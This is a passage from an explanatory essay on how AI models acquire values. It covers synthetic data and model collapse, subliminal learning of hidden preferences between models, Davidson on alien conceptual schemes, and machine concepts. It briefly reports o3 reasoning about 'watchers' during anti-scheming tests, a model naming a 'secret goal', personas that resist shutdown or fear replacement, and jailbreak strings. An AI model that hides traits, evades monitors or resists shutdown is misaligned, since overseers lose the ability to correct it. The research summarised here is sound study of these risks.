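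But a shared list of values settles few of the questions people bring to a model. Nearly everyone values both kindness to parents and freedom to choose one's own life, and the woman with the ill father is asking which should take priority. The core can also be narrower than it appears. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) uses Schwartz's values to judge whether a debate has reached consensus, so it would record an agreement about filial piety only as tradition, benevolence or a similar value. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluations help shape what they measure. If developers trained models to score well on the shared list, categories outside it could gradually disappear from the models' advice without anyone deciding to remove them.

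A reasonable compromise is to use the shared core to limit what a model will help with, and to allow for differences within that limit. National averages are a poor guide to those differences because even a large majority can leave out millions of people. If a model always gave the majority's answer, it would tell a daughter in the minority what her neighbours think, which she probably already knows. A model that understood filial piety could instead ask what she believes she owes her father and help her act on that belief, whether she decides to stay or leave.

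## What changes when models learn from text written by models

Language models wrote much of the training text in the experiments described so far, including the stories about AI systems that behave well and the dialogues about everyday problems in East and Southeast Asia. Developers also use a good deal of model-written text, called synthetic data, in ordinary training. A model that learns from synthetic data gets human concepts second-hand, from model output that may favour some human views over others.

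### How much of the text is synthetic

Much synthetic data comes from rephrasing, in which a developer asks a model to rewrite an ordinary web page more clearly or turn it into questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares prompts and models for rephrasing and uses the best combination to produce 486 billion tokens. Models also write textbooks. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a small Mistral model wrote chapters of about 450 tokens, often with exercises, using web pages as starting points.

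The share of synthetic text varies widely. *K2-V2* (2025) reports about 950 billion words of synthetic questions and answers for a pretraining run of about 12 trillion tokens, or roughly a tenth. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion tokens that the data firm DatologyAI generated for Arcee's Trinity Large model, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. If all of this text went into the largest training mixture, of 20 trillion tokens, models wrote about 40% of that mixture. Companies that don't publish their training recipes may use more or less.

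*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained only on synthetic text, which their developers generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles and designed to cover all of training in a single stage. A model with 600 million weights could answer questions without any post-training, whereas the same model trained on web text gave no valid answers until it was post-trained. This approach makes it hard to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training on a model's values, because the same text serves both purposes.

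In ordinary post-training, models write example answers and judge which of two answers is better. Developers also use distillation, often to make a small model (the student) behave like a larger one (the teacher). People also post model-written text online, where developers collect it along with other text.

### How a common view crowds out a rarer one

Suppose 70% of the advice in a model's training text tells the woman with the ill father to take the job abroad, and 30% tells her to stay. The model learns both views but slightly favours the commoner one when it writes. The next model learns only from this model's advice and does the same. If $p$ is the share of advice that says to go, and each generation increases the log-odds by half, then

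$$\log\frac{p_{\text{next}}}{1-p_{\text{next}}} = 1.5\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Over three generations, the split becomes about 78 to 22, then 87 to 13, then 95 to 5. By then the advice to stay has nearly disappeared, although nobody has argued against it.

A model might favour the more common view for ordinary reasons. Developers often make a model's writing more predictable by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely options. At temperature $T$, the model raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so with two options, a temperature of 2/3 multiplies the log-odds by 1.5. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. The models that Liu and colleagues trained on mixed opinions tended to exaggerate the majority.

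The example assumes that every generation shifts the split in the same direction and that no new human text corrects it. If half of each generation's training text is human advice with the original 70 to 30 split, the majority rises to about 88% and stops there. If the models reproduce the proportions they learned, the split does not tend to move in either direction. If the models are biased towards one view, they may push the split towards it, whichever view is more common.

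Even a model with no bias can lose rare concepts by chance. Suppose one document in a million explains *taarof*, and each generation of models writes a million documents. A given generation has about a 37% chance of writing none that explain it, and a model that learns only from that generation can't recover the idea. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats this kind of training as a random walk in which a model's weights drift away from the original data, and finds that any bias in what each model learns speeds up the loss.

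### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiments on this process in *Nature* in 2024. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes their setup as a chain of models, each learning from data that earlier models had produced. The models gradually lost information about the original human data, starting with rare events. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse, and many people took it as a warning about what would happen as AI-generated text filled the internet.

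The main reply was that developers don't throw away their human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurred when each generation's synthetic data was added to the human data instead of replacing it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), however, cites a result in which collapse persists even when human and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that developers may need fresh human data in every round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

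Rephrased web pages are also safer than the text in Shumailov's chain, because each one starts from something a person wrote. So the worst outcome, in which models end up repeating themselves, seems avoidable. But a model's values can shift even if its writing doesn't get worse. In the example where half the advice is human, every answer could be fluent and sensible while the majority view grew from 70% to 88%.

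### Tests of opinions and stereotypes

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tracked political opinions through 20 generations of training. They fine-tuned a small base model on tweets by American senators, had it write new tweets, and added these to a pool with more human ones. They then trained a fresh base model on a sample from the pool and repeated the process. A larger model rated how left-wing or right-wing the results were.

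Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing collections of tweets both became more moderate. Moderately left-wing collections moved further left, while moderately right-wing ones ended up leaning left, so the majority leaning did not always prevail. The tweets seem to have moved towards a point somewhat left of centre, probably because the base models brought their own leanings from pretraining to every generation. The tweets still became less varied, because neutral ones gradually replaced extreme ones.

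The amount of synthetic text mattered too. In a separate experiment on general tweets, Kovač and colleagues found almost no loss of quality or diversity when one sixteenth of the text added to the pool was synthetic. The losses grew with the synthetic share until it reached about half, then levelled off. When they trained models on several kinds of text at once, the properties of the Reddit posts, for example, had little effect on how the Wikipedia paragraphs changed. A model's advice might therefore become less varied while its encyclopedia articles stay much the same.

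Stereotypes can grow stronger in the same way. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on biographies of people in 28 professions, then repeatedly on biographies it had written itself. To test it, they gave it human biographies that they had kept out of its training and asked it to choose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession $c$ they calculated

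$$\text{gap}_c = (\text{share of men correctly identified}) - (\text{share of women correctly identified})$$

and combined the squares of these gaps into one score. The score was 13.2 after training on human biographies. It rose to 15.8 after one round of synthetic ones and 20.4 after four. The model became relatively better at recognising women as nurses and men as professors, so it was strengthening associations already in the human text. After the first round, its accuracy on a test of general knowledge had hardly changed (42.0%, down from 42.1%), so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the problem.

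The later rounds are harder to interpret. When the model wrote biographies from a few examples instead of completing the openings of human ones, the score peaked at 18.8 after two rounds and fell to 13.5 after five, by which point the model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test. Proskurina and colleagues point out that the model became better at predicting its training text, but they measured this on each round's own text, which may have become easier to predict. Although a belief about who does which job is not a value, the same process could strengthen the expectation that a daughter, and not her brother, will give up a job to nurse their father.

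### A love of cats hidden in numbers

Preferences can also pass between models through text unrelated to those preferences. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They instructed a teacher model to love cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and asked it to name its favourite animal. After training on 25,800 lists, one student named cats 87% of the time.

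Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. It is easiest to follow if training, and not an instruction, has made the teacher love cats. Suppose this training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The teacher's outputs on number prompts then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how strongly each output depends on each weight. A student with the original weights has the same $J$. If it takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's (measured by squared error), its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's original change is

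$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top}J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student can't move in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, and it usually moves at least slightly towards it, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that started from another model, because its $J$ is different.

The evidence mostly fits this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Qwen students named cats 2.0% of the time before training on an OLMo teacher's numbers and 1.2% afterwards. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between different small models, but it was much weaker than between identical ones. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the teacher's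 animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% of students did, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but it is much stronger with one.

The student may not acquire anything as stable as a value. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in the prompt. In one setting, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time with that instruction and 13% without it. Nief and colleagues also argued that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Feng and colleagues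 have since shown that training all the weights can also produce the effect, given 500,000 lists of numbers. But they tested their students with the same opening instruction used in training, so their results don't show whether the preference persists without it.

It is also uncertain whether the teacher passes on a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier experiments used teachers that favoured the animal being tested. The student may therefore have learned to prefer owls, or only to bring them up more often. Using a teacher that hated owls would help to distinguish these possibilities. If its student also named the owl as its favourite animal, the student would have picked up the concept of owls but not the teacher's attitude towards them.

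### Opinions passed on through schoolwork

Developers rarely train models on lists of random numbers, but they often train small models on a larger model's answers to ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues tested whether opinions pass across in this way. Their teachers were Llama models that they had trained to agree with one of two opposing groups, such as Democrats or Republicans. The teachers answered 5,000 common-sense puzzles, 5,000 exam questions and 5,000 school maths problems, and the students learned to reproduce the answers to one of these sets. If students $S^+$ and $S^-$ learned from teachers with opposite opinions, then

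$$\text{preference gap} = \text{agreement}(S^+) - \text{agreement}(S^-)$$

where both scores measure agreement with the first group.

The average gap was positive for every kind of question and every student model. But the gaps were small, averaging 3.6 percentage points for the Llama student, 1.5 for Qwen and 5.6 for OLMo, compared with 62.8 for the teachers.

The students here did not start from the teacher's model, so they did not meet Cloud and colleagues' condition. This does not rule out the effects, partly because the condition concerns how strong the transfer is, and these effects are weak, like the ones Tang and colleagues found between different models. The training material also differs. A list of numbers carries almost no meaning, but a worked solution to a maths problem leaves room for tone and choice of words. Feng and colleagues describe related experiments in which a teacher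 that favours something, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests. Models from other families pick up the preference from these answers even after researchers remove every one that refers to it. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and models could often identify by reading them. Any student that understands language can learn from such traces, whatever weights it started with.

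Some of the transfer may also have been a habit of choosing certain option numbers. The opinion questions had numbered options, and when Liu and colleagues reversed their order, models trained on these questions mostly swung towards the other group. So the models had partly learned to prefer certain numbers. On the common-sense puzzles, which also had numbered options, different teachers chose "1" from 13% to 95% of the time, although it was correct for 51% of the puzzles. A student that copied this habit could appear to have picked up an opinion. The habit can't easily explain the results for the maths problems, which had no options, or for the exam questions, which had lettered options that the teachers chose about equally often. But with gaps this small, it is hard to say how much of the transfer was about politics or religion.

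The two sets of results are compatible if traits pass from teacher to student by two routes. One depends on exact patterns of tokens that affect only a nearly identical model, and the other on wording and habits that any model can pick up. Researchers could separate them by having an unrelated model paraphrase the teacher's answers before the student trains on them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that paraphrasing destroys the hidden signal in subliminal learning, so any opinion the student still picked up would probably have come from the meaning of the text.

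### What rewriting removes

Paraphrasing can also remove information about writers that their style carries. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 3 polish texts by people who had answered questionnaires about their personality or moral values, or whose age, gender or political party was known. The rewritten texts kept nearly all of the original meaning. In a related test on Reddit stories and research abstracts, rewriting usually made the texts more alike in complexity.

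The researchers then used classifiers to predict authors' traits from their writing. For moral values, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.640 on the originals to 0.578 on the rewritten texts. Guessing would score 0.521, so the classifiers lost about half of their advantage over it. On the rewritten texts, they also more often mistook authors for Democrats, for people with strong moral concerns and for people with little empathy.

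Some of this loss may be due to the method, because the classifiers were trained only on original texts and might have been more accurate if they had also been trained on rewritten ones. The evidence from individual words is also mixed. People who valued loyalty more used slightly more words about friends, and rewriting reduced this correlation from 0.075 to 0.060. Sourati and colleagues count the link as lost because it was no longer statistically significant, but the change is tiny. The much stronger link between valuing purity and using religious words did not weaken (0.206 before rewriting and 0.211 after).

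If rephrasing does weaken these links, it could affect the characters a model learns in pretraining. A model learns what a devout grandmother or an angry teenager would say partly from how such people write. A model trained on trillions of tokens of polished text might learn just as much about loyalty but less about who cares about it and how they talk about it. Post-training would then draw on a narrower range of characters. Nobody has tested this, but developers could by pretraining one model on original web pages and another on rephrased versions of them.

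### Priorities before categories

A model that writes about families still has to use human categories. Its stories contain cruel stepmothers and loyal brothers, and its advice mentions duty, guilt and fairness, because text without them would make little sense to readers. Filtering synthetic text for quality will tend to keep these categories for the same reason, but it does little to preserve the balance between them. Advice that puts a woman's career first can be just as well written as advice that puts her father first, so the split could shift from 70–30 to 95–5 without any test of text quality detecting it. Subliminal learning also seems to work mostly on concepts a model already has, since a student model can hardly acquire a preference for cats from lists of numbers unless it already has a concept of cats.

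Synthetic data may change a model's priorities long before it changes its main categories. Rare categories are more vulnerable, because few documents explain them and a model may only partly understand them. A model that takes *xiao* to mean obedience could rephrase a subtle essay about what parents and children owe each other as a clear page about obeying one's parents. A model trained on that page would still learn the word, but it would have to learn the rest of the concept from other documents.

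## Whether a model could come to value things humans have no concept of

Even text written by models describes the world in human terms. But developers also train models with rewards, sometimes on work that no human has done, and a model might come to favour something that people have no word for. Lacking a word is a fairly mild problem, because people can often understand a concept once someone explains it. English speakers long had no word for sexism, for example, but most people can grasp the concept when it is explained. It would be much stranger if a model valued something that no explanation could convey to us.

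### Davidson's argument against alien schemes

If two groups had entirely different conceptual schemes, neither could translate what the other said. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that nobody could have a reason to believe in such a scheme. Roughly, the argument is:

1. Suppose some creatures have a language, and therefore a scheme, that we can't translate at all.
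2. To call their noises a language, we need a reason that doesn't depend on translating any of them.
3. One possible reason is that the noises organise the world. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so we would have to know which things the creatures were sorting, and we could only pick those out with concepts like our own.
4. Another possible reason is that the noises fit the creatures' experience. But sentences that fit all possible experience are simply true, so we would have to know that the creatures' sentences were mostly true without being able to translate them.
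5. We have no grip on what makes a foreign sentence true apart from translating it. To explain when "Schnee ist weiss" is true, we say that it is true if snow is white.
6. So we would have no reason to call the noises a language, or to credit the creatures with a scheme.

Davidson then considers languages we can translate only in part. Suppose a friend watches a ketch (a kind of sailing boat) go by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." She may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or she may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. To decide, we have to assume she is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat and that it is moving. Davidson calls this assumption charity, and thinks nobody can interpret a speaker without it. Once we have made it, any remaining disagreement could be a difference in concepts or in beliefs, and we have no general principle for deciding which.

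This still allows many smaller differences. Davidson accepts that one language may have a word with no match in another, as long as enough of the rest translates for people to explain the gap. Filial piety is a good example. He also points out that Whorf, who thought Hopi and English could not be calibrated, used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

Some critics accept that conceptual schemes can't be wholly alien but think Davidson goes too far when he rejects the idea of a scheme. Others doubt that understanding requires so much agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that people often reason in deviant ways and that we can still translate what they say.

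Thomas Nagel objected that some concepts could be too hard for us. Someone whose mental age stays at nine can't grasp much of mathematics, and our understanding might be similarly limited compared with that of other beings. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, replies that this explains the idea's appeal but doesn't answer philosophers' arguments against it. Edward's better example is a child who knows the rules of chess and asks why a player has resigned. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The child has every concept in the explanation (king, move, checkmate) but can't follow it, however often they demonstrate it on the board. So a truth can be beyond someone's understanding even if they have all the concepts it involves.

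A model might prefer one plan for a city's water supply to another because of 10,000 small effects on health, cost and fairness. Nobody could follow the whole comparison, but every value in it would be familiar.

Davidson's argument is also less convincing for values than for languages. To credit creatures with a language, we have to make some sense of what they say, but we can often tell what an animal favours without translation. A biologist can establish that moths prefer one flower to another even if the two smell the same to people. If values are stable tendencies to favour some things over others, researchers could find that a model favours something before they knew how to describe it.

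### The world or a world

Two philosophers of media have argued about whether Davidson's conclusion applies to language models. In *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024), M. Beatrice Fazi argued that a model constructs its own representational reality, which she called "a world" as distinct from the world. A model can connect the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare", but it has no memories of summers on the coast, and on Fazi's account its words don't refer to anything outside the model.

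Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, objects that Davidson taught us to distrust the idea of such a separate world. People understand most of what models write, and they can recognise a false statement as a mistake only because the rest of the text is about objects they know. Denson adds that the people who wrote the training text connect the model to those objects, somewhat as senses would.

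Denson argues that there is no more reason to call the numbers inside a model a language than to call a brain's electrical activity one. Nobody can translate those numbers into English, but on Denson's view this isn't a failure of translation, so it doesn't support the objection that the alien scheme is in the numbers and not in the model's sentences.

In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi denies that her view leads to relativism and thinks Davidson misrepresented the philosophers of science he was attacking. Thomas Kuhn had written that scientists before and after a revolution work in different worlds, but he later explained that the mismatch was local and might affect only a group of related terms. Paul Feyerabend thought people could overcome such mismatches through practice and immersion, much as someone can learn a language by living among its speakers.

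Denson is more convincing about the language that models produce, since a scheme that answers questions about train times and divorce in fluent English can't be very alien. But Kuhn's local version matters more for values. A model could agree with people about rivers, chairs and most of ethics, and still have a small group of interlocking concepts that nobody could match with human ones. Denson's point about the writers of the training text also covers only what a model learned from that text, not any categories it forms later while being rewarded for results.

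### Do different networks find the same categories?

The concepts that models share with people might not be especially human. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that different neural networks are coming to represent the world in similar ways because they all model the same world. A network trained on photographs and one trained on text both learn from data about the same objects, so as they improve, they should come to represent the relationships between those objects in similar ways.

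To compare two networks, the researchers check whether they treat the same items as similar. If $N_f(x)$ is the set of the $k$ items that network $f$ places closest to item $x$, and $N_g(x)$ is the same for network $g$, then

$$\text{alignment} = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{|N_f(x) \cap N_g(x)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means that the same items are always closest to each other in the networks. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more similar to each other. Better language models were also more similar to vision models when the language models were given captions and the vision models were given the matching pictures.

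Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find a representation that works well, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

The highest scores between language and vision models were only about 0.16. That is well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance for ten neighbours among a thousand items, but most of the neighbours still differ. The researchers say they don't know whether the gap is noise or a real difference. They also note that pictures and text carry different information, and that people may be choosing designs that make networks resemble humans.

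A later result supports the hypothesis for text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples. However, text models learn from much the same websites and books, so their similarity may come from human writing rather than from the world it describes. Comparing text models with vision models avoids some of this problem, though people also decided what to photograph.

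It is even less clear what values models would converge on. Models that predict well should converge on an accurate account of what people value, since knowing what people praise and blame improves prediction. But training a model to predict doesn't penalise it for caring too little about betrayal. The reward models that Christian and colleagues built from Llama ranked love and freedom differently from those they built from Gemma, though both presumably represented the two concepts well.

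A philosopher who believes in moral facts might expect capable models to converge on them too, as they do on arithmetic. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis gives this only limited support, because it concerns representations that help networks predict data. It would apply to a moral fact only if that fact affected the data in some way that human opinions about it did not already explain.

Researchers could learn more from a network that had never seen any human writing, such as one trained only on films of nesting birds. It would probably form something like a category for parental care, because that helps to predict which adult will return with food. A category of neglect that included blame would be much less useful for prediction, because birds don't blame each other. The network might therefore share some of the description in our thick concepts without the evaluation.

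### Concepts from chess and Go

Some networks have learned useful concepts that people did not teach them. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from millions of moves by earlier players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Fazi (2020) recounts in *Beyond Human* that AlphaGo Zero needed a few days where AlphaGo had needed months, and that it reached a superhuman level. Fazi takes this as a sign that machines can form abstractions that work even though people have no adequate representation of them.

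An experiment with AlphaZero, a related system that taught itself chess, is more hopeful. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal states that distinguished its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept the directions that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than games between strong human players, which suggested that the concepts these directions represented were new to people. They then found chess positions to illustrate each concept.

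Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, and four players is a very small group. The researchers had also kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, so the test excluded those that were hardest to teach. Still, the result suggests that a good player can learn a concept that is missing from centuries of human chess.

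None of these concepts is itself a value. AlphaZero's training rewarded it for winning, an aim any beginner understands, and the new concepts helped it win. Similarly, Edward's child clearly understands checkmate but has no idea how the player will get there. A system's use of unfamiliar means is therefore weak evidence that it has unfamiliar aims.

But means can turn into ends, as they did for Heyes's Victorian child, who came to enjoy standing up for adults. Suppose a model is rewarded for running warehouses cheaply and learns that costs fall when the stock is in a certain arrangement, which depends on thousands of quantities and has no name. If the model later kept restoring that arrangement even when this raised costs, it would have started to favour something that people had no concept of.

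### Words for what models represent

If a model has a concept that people lack, people can invent a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words both for machine concepts they want to understand and for human concepts they want to teach to machines. To create a word, researchers add a new entry to a model's vocabulary and adjust only that entry, using examples of what the word should mean. Because nothing else in the model changes, the new word has to draw on distinctions the model can already make.

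In follow-up work, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain such words in plain English. An explanation can sound sensible and still be wrong, and they tested each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and checking whether it had the same effect on the answers. They also found ordinary words that seem to people unrelated to the concept but change the model's behaviour in a similar way, which they call "machine-only synonyms".

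A machine-only synonym could arise because the model groups things together for a reason people haven't noticed, or it could be an accident of training with no concept behind it. The researchers worked mostly with familiar concepts such as flattery and answer length, so their experiments test the method but provide little evidence about how many unfamiliar concepts models have.

A new word would help most if people could learn to use it themselves. The engineers in the warehouse example might call the model's favourite arrangement "settled", look at several hundred settled and unsettled warehouses, and learn to recognise new settled ones at a glance. They would then have a new descriptive concept, but they might still see no point in keeping a warehouse settled. If so, they would resemble Williams's anthropologist, who can apply the villagers' concepts but doesn't share their concerns.

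### What long training on rewards might add

Language models, unlike AlphaZero, start reinforcement learning with a large stock of human concepts. It is unclear whether enough training on rewards would lead them to form others. Marks and colleagues cite conflicting evidence about how much post-training teaches from scratch. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption methods that were rare in their pretraining text, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out what models learned in pretraining. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have gained abilities that the base models lacked.

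Marks and colleagues report that the few internal features that appear only after post-training often relate to refusing requests, responding to false information or answering questions about the model's own emotions. People have ordinary words for all of these. The features might be new combinations of human concepts that suit an assistant's work, but researchers don't yet know how much of what they represent is really new.

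Models' written reasoning provides another clue. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that o3, which OpenAI trained heavily with reinforcement learning, used some English words in peculiar ways when it reasoned. For instance, it wrote about "watchers", apparently meaning people who might be monitoring it. Its uses of "disclaim" and "overshadow" were often harder to understand.

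This resembles the case of the ketch and the yawl. A reader can work out what "watchers" means because most of the surrounding text is normal English and o3 really was in a situation where people might be watching. The concept is an old one expressed in an unusual way. If more and more of the words changed like this, readers would have less familiar text to interpret them by and might no longer be able to tell a new concept from a careless use of language.

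Marks and colleagues are unsure whether models will develop a private language of this sort. They expect a model's reasoning to stay readable if the model treats it as the assistant character's thoughts. If the model treats it only as a calculation that leads to a good answer, there is less to keep it in ordinary English. Even an unreadable calculation could serve a familiar aim, as AlphaZero's did when it played to win.

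### Many copies and no lasting memory

A model can also face situations for which human values provide little guidance. Thousands of copies of an assistant may work at the same time, and a copy may remember nothing from one conversation to the next. Suppose a woman tells an assistant about her illness, and the assistant promises not to tell her husband. The next day her husband talks to another copy, which has access to her medical notes but no record of the promise. It is unclear whether that copy would break a promise by telling him. Humans make promises on the assumption that whoever makes a promise can remember it and is the only one who has to keep it.

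Courage and guilt are also hard to apply to an assistant. People admire courage partly because a brave person risks the only life she has, and it isn't obvious what an assistant risks when a company turns off one of its copies. People usually feel guilt about their own actions, but one copy may or may not be responsible for what another copy with the same weights did.

Under the persona selection model, an assistant would fill such gaps by borrowing from characters in its training text. Some of those characters are poor guides. A model that imitated a human employee might resent working without pay or fear being replaced, and one that imitated a film computer might resist being turned off. Marks and colleagues therefore suggest writing new kinds of character for the training text. Their examples of traits rare in fiction include uncertainty about one's own nature, the ability to coordinate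 with many copies of oneself, and comfort with being turned off, being modified and having no lasting memory.

They describe Anthropic's constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to create such a character, which post-training then draws out. In the constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what memory and continuity mean for an entity like it, without assuming that its case is like a human's. Anthropic also warns that copies of a model tend to make the same choices, so their mistakes can add up. Human professionals seldom have to worry that everyone else in their job will make the same mistake at the same time.

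These characters seem to extend the human conceptual scheme without leaving it. Anthropic says in the constitution that it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default. A developer could write a character who treats a promise as binding on every copy of itself that learns of it, and any reader would understand the rule, although no human has ever needed it. Davidson's similar example is relativity theory, which changed the idea of simultaneity so much that a whole branch of science looked different, but physicists could explain the change in the language they already had.

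The extension might also continue without much human help. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots gets into the training data of later ones, and may gradually build up a concept of an AI assistant that future models use. Researchers have already found that features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active when an assistant talks to a user. After several generations, models might have written most of the text about how a good assistant treats its copies. People could probably still understand the resulting concept, since the text would be in human languages, but they would have done little to shape it.

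### What would count as evidence

Strange behaviour by itself is poor evidence of an alien value. When someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed it with "making paperclips". Wanting to make paperclips is far from ordinary human concerns, but people invented that goal, and it is a standard example in stories and arguments about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Claude's post-training rewarded any such goal.

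Other strange behaviour is error. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and certain strings of near-gibberish can make them answer harmful requests. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a character in a novel who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have been mistaken, in which case we learn nothing about the character from the remark. A real value, by contrast, should show up as a stable preference across many situations, and a capable model should find new ways to satisfy it when the usual way is blocked.

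If researchers found a preference like that, they could test whether human concepts express it. They would first look for an internal direction that predicts what the model chooses. They would then give people the best description anyone could write, of any length, and ask them to predict new choices:

$$\text{gap} = (\text{choices predicted from the internal direction}) - (\text{choices predicted by people})$$

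where both terms are shares of the same set of new choices. In an invented example, the direction might predict 95% of the choices and people 60%, which would leave a gap of 35 percentage points. The description has failed to capture something, though the fault could lie with whoever wrote it.

The next step would be to teach people the missing concept, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters. People could study a few thousand of the model's choices and learn a new word for whatever the model seems to favour. If the gap closed, that would mean humans had lacked the concept but could learn it. They might then find that they cared about it too, or decide that the model should not value it.

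A gap that remained after years of teaching would be much more surprising. Even then, people might have all the right concepts but be unable to combine enough of them at once. Researchers could test this by giving people software that calculates with familiar quantities, such as cost, pain and fairness. If people could then predict the model's choices, the value would be a very complicated mixture of things they already understood. If they still couldn't, but other models learned to predict the choices from the same examples, researchers could reasonably suspect that the model valued something human concepts could not express.
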